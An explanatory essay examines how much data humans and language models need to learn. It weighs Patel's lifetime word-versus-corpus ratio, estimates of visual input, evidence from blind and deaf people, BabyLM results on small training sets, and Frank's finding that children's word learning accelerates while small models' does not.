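# Comparing how much data and practice humans and AI models need to learn

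## What is counted when humans and AI models are compared as learners

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of competence. People pick up many skills from far less material than AI models need, and researchers disagree about how big the gap is, where it comes from and whether it matters. The latest round of that argument began in June 2026 with *The data black hole at the center of AI*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the words a person hears and reads by adulthood with the text used to train a leading language model. He put the difference at "close to a million fold". He thinks models have improved mostly because developers gave them more and better data, and much less because they got better at learning from it.

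Much of the disagreement over a ratio like that is about what to count in its numerator and denominator.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that together turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. The network reads text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One full pass over the training set is an epoch, and a developer who is short of text can run several.

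Fine-tuning then changes the weights further using a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images with expert descriptions. Reinforcement learning changes them too, but by trial and error. The model makes complete attempts at a task (rollouts), a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences between answers, or from a program that checks a sum or runs code.

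After that the model goes into use, and its weights normally stay fixed. It can still learn in a sense. A running copy given the manual for an unfamiliar program can often follow it straight away. This is in-context learning, which *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) defines as adapting to a new task at the time of use, from demonstrations in the prompt, without changing the weights. What the model learns this way lasts for one session, meaning one conversation or piece of work, unless surrounding software saves notes and feeds them into the next.

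The question of how much data a model needs to learn something has at least two answers, one for the weights and one for the context, and they can differ widely. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), recall of a set of facts was 0.80 with the facts in the prompt and 0.30 after the researchers had written the same facts into the weights. The form of the data also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned twenty facts one after another, and varied examples of a fact helped them use it on unseen questions more than strict repetition did.

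*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compares learning from material in the context with learning by updating the weights. A fairly small model attempted 109 tasks from four settings, such as fixing bugs in a single code repository, and was scored on each task before it could learn from it. With no learning between tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its past attempts in the context raised that to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. Learning in context lets the model use new experience on the next task, but space is limited and reading the extra material takes computation. Weight updates persist and take up no space in the context, but they take a lot of computation and can damage performance on other tasks. The model made sixteen parallel attempts in every round, so even its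 learning in context was hardly learning from one try.

People have no clean division between a fixed brain and a temporary context. Someone who reads a manual in the morning and uses it in the afternoon has presumably changed something lasting, and has also drawn on twenty-odd years of other reading. It is a judgement whether to compare this with a model's pretraining, its fine-tuning or its behaviour within one session, and the choice greatly changes the ratio between the amounts of data counted for the person and the model.

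### Skill, priors and experience

Researchers who compare learning algorithms have a simple formula. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), the sample efficiency of an algorithm, for a given task and a given score, is

1 ÷ (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task).

A sample is whatever unit of experience the comparison counts, such as a word, a game step, a mile driven or an attempt at a problem. The formula compares how much data each learner needs to reach the same performance, because a learner that needs twice as many samples is half as efficient. Comparing scores would be harder to interpret, since nobody knows whether twice the score means twice the ability.

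That works well for two algorithms that both start from nothing. A person never does, and neither does a pretrained model. What a learner brings to a task before the counting begins is its prior, whether it comes from evolution, earlier life or earlier training. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed a definition of intelligence with priors built in. Intelligence, for Chollet, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Leaving out the averaging over tasks, and holding the skill reached constant, a task counts towards the total roughly as

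generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill here means only performance on the task. Experience is what the learner took in while learning the task. Chollet measured it as new and relevant information, so a tenth reading of the same page adds almost nothing. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. If two students get the same mark after the same number of practice questions, but one practised on last year's paper and the examiner reused it, that student has mostly shown a good memory. A student whose parents taught the subject at home starts with more prior knowledge, so the same mark is again weaker evidence of an ability to learn.

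Patel also opens with one definition of intelligence, as sample efficiency. His version keeps experience and drops the other two terms from the definition, though he argues about evolution and earlier life later in the essay. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, casts doubt on reducing the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet's quantities are also hard to use in practice because they depend on the length of the shortest possible program that solves a task, which nobody can compute in general, let alone for a human learner. People therefore count samples and argue about priors separately.

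### Five choices behind any ratio

A ratio comparing how much experience humans and AI models need to learn depends on five choices, which are often unstated: what unit to measure experience in, when to start counting, what level of performance counts as having learned (the competence criterion), whether to count repeated or self-generated experience, and whether to assign the total to one user or divide it among many.

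The choice of unit can reverse the result of a comparison. A child receives far less data than a language model if the unit is words, but may receive more if everything that reaches the child's eyes is counted, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test built from unfamiliar games, the ARC Prize Foundation lists data, time, compute and risk as resources a learner might use efficiently, but it chose to count only actions, meaning moves that change the state of the game. Reasoning and tool calls between moves are not counted. The time a person spends looking at the screen is not counted either, so the rule is even-handed, but a model that does a great deal of computation before each move looks as efficient as one that does very little, if both take the same number of actions.

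The comparison also depends on what each learner has seen beforehand. In a memory test described in *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory* (2022), people saw each picture once. To recognise the pictures as accurately as people did, models with no earlier training needed dozens of passes, while pretrained models needed about ten. These models are now old, and even the pretrained ones needed more passes than people, but the reduction due to pretraining supports the LessWrong essay's description of sample efficiency as "poorly defined without a specification of priors". The philosopher Buckner goes further in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, arguing that the usual complaint about "data-hungry" networks rests on a biased comparison between humans and machines.

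The choice of where to start counting can also make machines look more efficient than they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. That number seems close to what a human might need, but it leaves out the training of the stronger model. Patel argues that even if pretraining is discounted as the machine's substitute for evolution, humans and models can still be compared on marginal data, the additional data an already trained learner needs for one new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but he thinks pretrained models still need something like that.

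Changing the competence criterion can affect measured learning efficiency as much as changing the learner. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) presents a method for training models on human choices between answers. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that had used 200,000, a tenfold gain. The projected gain is a thousandfold at the performance level the new method would reach with a million choices. Although the second figure is an extrapolation, it shows why "ten times more efficient" means little without a stated performance level. Comparing people with models is harder still because they rarely have the same strengths, so a pass mark that one reaches easily may be difficult for the other.

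Repeated and self-generated experience is the hardest to count. Many simple reinforcement learning methods use a sample once and then discard it, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, while others use their samples to build a model of the environment and learn from its predictions. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) effectively leaves such predicted experiences out of its count. A model first learned from trial and error in context, and a further training step then moved the lessons into its weights. That step adds no samples to the total because it involves no new contact with the environment. On software tasks, the model reached 51.4% success, against 17.7% for a standard reinforcement learning method, with 9.6 times fewer samples from the environment. The comparison also counts every sample in the standard method's run, even if its best score came earlier,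 so the 9.6 figure is probably somewhat too high.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, objects to this kind of accounting in a comment on the LessWrong essay. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If only 100 of those games had to involve an outside simulator and the rest could have happened "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. *Learning offline* (2021) describes how the brains of rodents and people also replay past experience. But as Byrnes points out, a person lost in a memory is mostly not taking in anything new. The amounts are also hard to compare, since 40 million games at one minute each would take 76 years without sleep. Byrnes seems right that the full count belongs in any comparison of how brains and machines learn. The smaller count is useful to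 an engineer who has plenty of computers but few real examples.

The last choice is whether to count a model's training data in full or spread it over all later uses, which is called amortisation. A person's learning serves one person, but a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, so amortisation can shrink the data per use to almost nothing.

### One skill, three ratios

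An invented example shows how much these choices affect the comparison. Ana, a customs clerk, learns a new form by working through 10 practice forms once each, and then fills in 19 out of 20 test forms correctly. A developer trains a language model for the same job on 100 practice forms. The model attempts each one 100 times and then also gets 19 out of 20 test forms right. Ten firms use the model, and each would otherwise have trained its own clerk on 10 forms.

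| What is counted | Model | Ana | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Different forms | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Different forms per firm | 10 | 10 | 1 |

All three ratios are correct. The ratio of 1,000 is probably the one to use for seeing how differently the model and a clerk learn. The developer cares about the ratio of 10 because it has to buy the practice forms. For a firm choosing between the model and a clerk, the ratio of 1 is more relevant, and with a thousand firms it would be 0.01.

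The ratio of the model's practice data to Ana's also depends on the pass mark. If the model can already fill in 12 out of 20 forms from the printed instructions alone, while Ana needs a couple of practice forms to get that far, then at a pass mark of 12 the model needs no practice data and the ratio is zero. If the count instead starts at Ana's birth and at the model's first token of pretraining, the customs forms are a negligible share of both totals.

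### Samples, compute, energy and money

Improving sample efficiency does not always save money, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Ana's rival goes from needing 100 practice forms and 10,000 attempts to needing 50 forms and 20,000 attempts, or 400 per form. Its sample efficiency, counted in forms, has doubled, but its compute efficiency has halved. Whether the developer saves money depends on prices. If an expert charges $40 to prepare a form and an attempt costs one cent, the bill falls from $4,100 to $2,200. If an attempt costs a dollar, as a long task might, the bill rises from $14,000 to $22,000.

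Real training has the same trade-off. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that cutting the cost of human labelling can raise the cost of generating and checking attempts. It adds that when nearly every attempt at a task gets the same score, training on that task can use a lot of compute while the model learns very little. It recommends that researchers report the amount of generation, checking and interaction alongside any gain in capability. The LessWrong essay predicts that most future gains in sample efficiency will require extra compute per example, though it gives one method that saves both data and compute.

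Energy use depends on hardware as well as on the method of learning. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Repeating a training run on more efficient chips takes less electricity but the same number of samples.

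## A lifetime of human input against a training corpus

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 32,000 words a day and about 210 million by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 48,000 times the 210 million words, and a hundred trillion is about 480,000 times. The ratio reaches a million at 210 trillion tokens.

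The division also mixes units, since Patel counts words for the person and tokens for the model. At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words are 280 million tokens. The two ratios then fall to 36,000 and 360,000, and a millionfold gap would require 280 trillion tokens, about eight times the largest corpus in the 2026 model reports discussed below. Reaching "close to a million fold" therefore requires a guess from the top of Patel's range. But he later gives a wider estimate, that humans are "somewhere between thousands to millions of times more sample efficient", and most of his argument would still hold if the gap were ten times smaller.

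### Words heard, by age

Researchers have measured how many words people hear much better for early childhood than for adolescence. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children between two months and four years old hear a few million words a year from adults. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gets a somewhat higher figure from transcripts of 42 children in two older studies. Adults in those transcripts spoke an average of 1,537 words an hour. Frank assumes 12 hours of exposure a day, which makes 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by the third birthday. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as many words, and Frank's approximate upper bound for age three is 30 to 40 million.

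Patel's assumptions come to about 970,000 words a month, just under the "soft upper bound" of a million that Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, set for speech alone. At that rate, a 20-year-old has heard a little over 200 million words. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million a year, so a keen reader might reach 400 million by 20. Children who grow up around little speech hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five. Without reading, they would reach about 30 million by 20. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for an average person of college age, which is near the top of this range.

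All the adult figures are extrapolations. Frank checked four more sets of recordings for the 2026 paper and found that the hourly rate of speech barely changed between 8 and 36 months, so assuming a constant rate is reasonable for toddlers. No one knows whether the rate holds for a fifteen-year-old who uses headphones and a phone.

### Corpus sizes

Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, as Frank noted in 2023, so Patel's range for leading models is partly guesswork. Developers who release their models' weights usually disclose how much data they used but rarely describe its contents well. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 such releases and found that 37 gave the amount of pretraining data. Only three met the audit's standard for describing the mix of subjects, and only two met it for the mix of languages.

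The 2026 figures cover a fourfold range. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA (2026) lists more than 20 trillion for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 trillion for the smaller of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 33 trillion for the larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion, and the LessWrong essay introduced in section one lists 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta.

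These numbers are less exact than they look, because developers can split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training a model on 12.5 trillion tokens, but some of those tokens span several words. The same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other schemes the developers tried.

The table below converts three of the corpora to words, again at three quarters of a word per token. That rate is for English, but the corpora also contain code, mathematics and other languages, so the ratios are rough.

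| Person | Words so far | A.X K2 (8.2 trillion tokens) | Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (33 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 3, average | 20 million | 310,000 | 580,000 | 1.2 million |
| Age 5, little speech | 6 million | 1.0 million | 1.9 million | 4.1 million |
| Age 5, upper bound | 60 million | 100,000 | 190,000 | 410,000 |
| Age 18, Patel's rate | 210 million | 29,000 | 55,000 | 120,000 |
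| Age 20, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 210,000 | 390,000 | 830,000 |
| Age 20, upper bound with reading | 400 million | 15,000 | 29,000 | 62,000 |

The ratio reaches a million or more only for small children, who can't do most of what these models do. For an adult who reads, it is in the tens of thousands, or a little over 100,000 for the largest corpus. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) describes the gap as 10 to 100 million words in early development against 1 to 10 trillion words for models. DeepSeek's corpus, at around 25 trillion words, is well above that range.

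### What the extra text buys

All of these ratios divide one learner's total input by another's. A total measures sample efficiency only if the learner stopped receiving input when it reached the level of competence being compared. People keep hearing words long after they can speak, and developers train models on far more text than a model needs to write a grammatical paragraph.

Older models show how misleading the totals can be. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The ratio of that total to an 18-year-old's 210 million words is about 1,800, while the ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 120,000. The ratio grew 66-fold in six years because developers kept adding text to make models more capable, not because models became worse at learning.

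Much of that ability is breadth. The A.X K2 corpus includes web pages, code, science, engineering and books, and the Motif 3 corpus adds a good deal of Korean. No one person knows all of that. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens teach a model what a thousand adults with different languages and occupations know between them. The human side of the comparison is then a thousand lifetimes of words, and the ratio drops from 120,000 to 120. That ratio is too low, because the thousand adults each had to learn basic things, such as what a door is and how to count, that a model only has to learn once. If the adults all knew the same things, the ratio would go back up to 120,000. Under this assumption, the right figure is somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from the totals alone.

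Breadth probably doesn't explain all of the difference, either. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists about 21.6 terabytes of open datasets behind a family of models (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Only a quarter is text from the web and from question-and-answer material. The largest dataset, at 8.4 terabytes, consists of reasoning, planning, games and rewrites. A rewrite presumably repeats much of its original's content in different words. Some of a modern corpus is therefore there to teach the same things again, and this seems to be a sign of slow learning.

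The human totals also overstate what people need. Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, and his lower estimate of a five-year-old's input is 6 million words. The need also changes with age, so a single ratio for all of childhood averages over large differences. For the 2026 paper, Frank fitted a statistical model to parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say. The number of times a child had to hear a word before using it fell steeply with age. In his example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

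Frank also suspected in 2023 that some of the apparent gap came from testing, because researchers give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expected a gap to remain because adults pass most tests for language models after far less reading. That argument is weaker now that models are tested on questions most adults would fail. *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, reports results on two collections of such expert-level questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On these tests the model does better than most adults after far more data, so the ratio of their data totals no longer compares two learners at the same level.

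### Counting what the eyes take in

Children take in much more than words. A child who hears "zebra" for the first time is often looking at one, and already knows about animals, legs and stripes. A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". In 2023, Frank offered rich sensory experience as one of three explanations for the speed of human learning, along with evolution and the social interaction in which children hear much of their language.

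Patel accepts that the senses add a lot, and thinks they bring a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Over 18 years of waking life, 10 billion tokens is 26 a second and 100 billion is 260. He doesn't explain how he converted sights and sounds into tokens, and other people's conversions give very different results.

The best-known calculation is by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, who presented it in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres, counting both eyes, and assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The visual total is therefore

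2 million × 10 bytes × 57.6 million ≈ 1,150 terabytes.

For text, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By this estimate, the four-year-old has seen about 57 times as much data as the model was trained on.

The LessWrong essay takes LeCun's sum up to the age of 12 and changes most of the inputs.

| Quantity | LeCun's inputs, to age 12 | LessWrong essay |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
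| Data per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Multiplier for two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Waking seconds | 173 million | 200 million |
| Visual total | 3,450 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| Data per token | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| Text total | 20 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | 170 | 15 |

The essay's biggest change to LeCun's estimate is the data rate per fibre. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured how much information guinea pigs' retinal cells send into the optic nerve, and estimated from this that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. With a million fibres, that is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The essay also adds only 20% for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. It rounds the waking time up because older children sleep less.

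For text, the essay uses a larger corpus but counts fewer bits per token. Storing a token takes about 16 bits, but English is so predictable that the essay assumes each character carries only about one bit of new information, or about four bits per four-character token. By this measure, the child's lead is a factor of 15. It would be a factor of 4 if the essay counted storage instead, because the text would take up 80 terabytes.

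The ratio depends on the corpus and the child's age. It rises from 15 to 18 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, and to 73 with A.X K2's 8.2 trillion. For a four-year-old, the corrected inputs give about 86 terabytes, which is roughly 4 times the text, compared with 57 times in LeCun's estimate.

Some of the remaining assumptions are shaky. The rate per fibre comes from another species, and adding up the rates treats the fibres as roughly independent, though neighbouring fibres probably carry some of the same information. A reader of the essay instead used a published figure of about a billion bits a second for all the senses, some 80 times the essay's rate for the eyes, and took the result as an upper bound.

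Whether the totals include predictable information matters more. The figure of 4 bits per token excludes everything an excellent guesser could have predicted from the text so far. The visual total, as the essay acknowledges, still includes information that is predictable over long stretches of time. For example, a child who spends an hour in the same kitchen keeps receiving nearly the same picture. If 90% of what the eyes send is predictable from what the child has already seen, the factor of 15 shrinks to 1.5, and at 99% the text corpus contains more information. No one in this exchange has a good estimate of that percentage.

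It also explains much of the difference between Patel's estimate and the essay's. At 16 bits a token, the essay's visual rate equals 750,000 tokens a second, thousands of times Patel's figure. Patel's figure makes sense only if a second of experience can be compressed into very few tokens, which may well be true of most seconds.

The factor of 15 leaves out images, which many models are also trained on. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model that was pretrained on text and images together. Byrnes, commenting on the essay, says that a comparison with sighted people should include the visual data in a model's training, and guesses that this data adds a lot of bytes.

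### People who cannot see or hear

Patel answers the argument from the senses more directly. He argues that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so billions of sensory tokens aren't what makes people smart. Byrnes makes a similar point about people blind from birth and deafblind people, and he thinks any chart comparing a child's sensory data with a training corpus should include them too.

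The position of blind and deafblind children on such a chart depends on how much data their other senses supply. Byrnes believes vision accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain, and vision and hearing together for more than 99.5%, though he says he didn't check this and that the method of calculation is controversial. If he is right, and sighted children get 300 terabytes through their eyes by the age of 12, a blind child gets about 3 terabytes in all and a deafblind child about 1.5. Both are well below the 20 terabytes of information in the text corpus. The essay's guess, however, is that the other senses might double the total, in which case a blind child would still receive 300 terabytes, 15 times the corpus.

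The two guesses differ by a factor of a hundred, and the strength of the argument depends on which is closer to the truth. By Byrnes's figures, blind people reach full human intelligence with less raw data than a language model gets. If the essay's figures are closer, blindness removes only half of the sensory data, so the fact that blind people think as well as anyone is weak evidence about how much data a mind needs.

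Neither Patel nor Byrnes offers much evidence about blind and deafblind people. For blindness alone the claim is hard to dispute, since people blind from birth work as lawyers, programmers and professors. Deafblindness from birth is rare, and its causes often affect the brain as well, so cases are hard to interpret in either direction. Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, is a poor example because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. If she was awake for ten hours a day until then, at the essay's rate she had taken in about 31 terabytes of visual data, already more than the information in the whole text corpus.

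Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent. This is plausible for someone who misses everything that hearing children overhear, but signs are words too, and a deaf child with fluent signers at home may see a great many of them. Frank's lower estimate is firmer support for the same conclusion. It implies that hearing people can reach age 20 on about 30 million words, a seventh of Patel's total.

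People blind from birth are not far behind sighted people in language and reasoning. This is strong evidence against one simple explanation, that humans learn these abilities from so few words because they also take in hundreds of terabytes of video.

Blind children learn without sight, but this doesn't show that sensory experience hardly matters. A blind child handles cups, bumps into tables, hears people talk about what they are doing, and gets answers to questions. Touch and movement can teach much of what sight teaches about objects and space. The child also has whatever evolution built into the human brain. A text-only model has had none of this, and no person has ever grown up on text alone. Even a modest amount of sensory experience, closely tied to the words that go with it, could contribute a lot to learning.

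## Models trained on no more than a child hears and sees

Researchers can train a model on about as many words as a child hears and then test what it has learned. This is more direct than comparing lifetime totals, which don't show how much a learner gets out of each word. If the model matches a child's command of language, developers must be using the trillions of additional tokens in larger training sets for something else. If it falls short, the gap measures a difference in learning, and it doesn't change when a company doubles the size of its corpus.

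### The BabyLM challenge

Academic researchers have run a contest called the BabyLM challenge every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. A child who hears words at the average rate in Frank's transcripts would reach 10 million by about 18 months and 100 million by about 15 years. The official 100-million-word corpus has 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. Entrants can also use their own text.

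The first two contests didn't limit how many times a model could read its training data, and in 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computing power tended to score higher. Since 2025 they have capped the total number of words a model reads, including repeats, at ten times the budget. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the cap. Children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, and poorer research groups can't afford hundreds of passes through the data. Even under the cap, a Strict-Small model can read 100 million words in all, while a child hears its 10 million once.

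The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score roughly 90%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) compares the best models from the first three contests and some related studies. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, before the cap on repetition, had the top scores, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Ten times the data therefore added five points. Bazin and colleagues see the same pattern across studies, and conclude that models learn much of their syntax from fewer than 10 million words. Where models did badly at 10 million words, more text usually didn't help much.

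Far more text doesn't seem to help much on BLiMP either. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models need far more text than a person encounters to learn ordinary grammar. Bazin and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old, whose syntax is already close to an adult's, has encountered about 50 million words. A model that scores 86% on BLiMP has trained on about twice as many, though it went through them many times.

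That comparison overstates the models' ability, because BLiMP mostly covers constructions that appear in any large body of text. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that researchers often use for small experiments, scored only 65% on a test of rarer constructions after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, whatever the size of the corpus. To turn "The boy who is crying is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Small models tend to learn a rule based on word order instead. Another criticism of BLiMP is that it presents sentences in pairs, whereas people can tell whether a single sentence is grammatical.

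Models trained on this little text do much worse on tests of meaning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, reproduce part of the Strict-Small leaderboard from 8 September 2026, when their own model was at the top. In one test, the model reads about objects being moved between boxes and has to choose, from five answers, what is in one of the boxes now. The ten models they list scored between 17% and 29%, and guessing would get 20%. Most preschoolers could say which box a toy is in after watching someone move it. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the models scored between 36% and 41%, and guessing would get 37.5%.

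These models also don't learn reliably in context. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing some fine-tuning tests with prompts, but concluded that the training sets were too small for this. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than any child hears.

Researchers disagree about what the contest shows about human language. Wilcox (2025), an organiser, concluded from the first edition that a model can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin and colleagues are responding to others who think such results refute Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little evidence to learn syntax without inborn constraints. The models fail most clearly on the rare constructions central to that argument, so the results don't refute it. Their failure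 doesn't show that Chomsky was right either, since a different learner without such constraints might succeed.

### Which changes helped

The most successful changes have been to the model's design or the exercise it trains on. GPT-BERT combines two exercises, predicting the next word and filling in a hidden one. The organisers retrained it under the new cap as a baseline for 2025. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat its best average of 63.0 on the language tasks, and the winner got 58.4. With 10 million words, the winner got 58.3, one point above the best version of GPT-BERT. That winner's training method repeatedly chose which words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict.

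The choice of training exercise can matter more than the size of the model. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a variant with 12 million parameters (weights) that scored 71% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, against 65% for a GPT-2 ten times larger, though the GPT-2 had the higher overall average, 37.4 to 35.4. Yang and colleagues' leading model scored 42.25, less than half a point ahead of the best outside entry. An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind that model, from reading the literature to running the experiments. The system added condensed restatements of passages to the training text, and later hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to use information from further back.

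The most popular idea in 2025 was a curriculum, which usually means ordering the text from simple to difficult. Teams have sorted the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. Bazin and colleagues report that none of these orderings improves scores consistently, and the best entries relied on other methods. Using the model's own predictions to choose what it practises has a bigger effect. The 2025 winners on language tasks did something similar by concentrating on hard words. Children's progress probably doesn't depend on careful ordering either, since Frank notes that parents don't usually fine-tune their speech to a child's level.

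Speech to children isn't clearly better training material than other text, and which text works better depends on what the test measures. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM mixture scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Britannica text, but 17 to 22 points lower on the test with the boxes.

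Choshen and colleagues report that no 2025 entry that used images beat the baselines, and none that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the Strict entries. This is weak evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because they can see and talk to people. But a teacher model that corrects sentences is a poor substitute for a parent. Also, only one entry used images, and the organisers accept that the way they supplied the images may have held such models back.

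### Children speed up and small models don't

Frank's 2026 paper also tested whether small language models trained on similar input need fewer repetitions of a word as they learn more, the way children do as they get older, and found that they don't. The parents' reports cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and come from five collections of word checklists, with at least three checklists for each child.

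Psychologists often picture word learning as filling buckets. Every word has a bucket, each time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and the child starts saying the word when the bucket is full. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" lets the drops change size as the child grows. The probability that a child says a particular word is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. Ability depends on age t, in months:

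θ = ξ + κ log(t ÷ 18) + log H.

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns at the start, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank fixes at 365. The exponent κ describes acceleration. When κ is 1, an hour of listening counts equally at any age, and when κ is above 1, later hours count for more.

The formula implies that the odds of a child saying a word are proportional to age raised to the power κ. Suppose 10% of otherwise identical children say "spoon" at 18 months, odds of 1 to 9. By 24 months they are a third older. If κ is 1, the odds also rise by a third, and 13% say it. If κ is 11.5, the odds become 27 times as high, and 75% say it.

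| Learners | Number of children | κ |
|---|---|---|
| American English, Thal | 639 | 11.5 |
| American English, Smith | 152 | 12.9 |
| American English, Marchman | 162 | 10.6 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 |
| GPT-2, up to 24 million words | none | about 1 |

The constant-drop version fits the children badly. It implies that they learn the words on the English checklists between the ages of 5 months and 21 years. Frank also refitted the model with easier words, harder words and random subsets of words, and κ stayed about the same.

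For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Frank measured how well the models predicted each word in context as training went on, because they have no equivalent of the day a child first says a word. The steepness of that improvement, in the same units as κ, was around 1.

A model going over the same transcripts again isn't much like a child hearing new sentences, so Frank ran a second version with 18 training sets of increasing size, from half a million words to 24 million, and trained ten models on each. These models didn't accelerate either. Children still had a far higher κ when Frank applied the models' method to them, so the difference doesn't come from measuring children and models differently.

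Each doubling of a model's training text removes about a fifth of the prediction error that more data could still remove, whether the text grows from 1 to 2 million words or from 10 to 20 million. In children, the equivalent share grows with age.

The data gap should therefore widen during early childhood. At 18 months, a child has heard about 10 million words and mostly speaks in single words. A good BabyLM model trained on 10 million words picks the grammatical sentence on BLiMP about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, because toddlers can't take BLiMP and understand more than they say, and the model was trained on the same text many times. Still, the child is probably not far ahead at this age. By the age of five, the child has heard three to five times as many words and talks in full sentences, while the best model gained only five points from ten times as much text.

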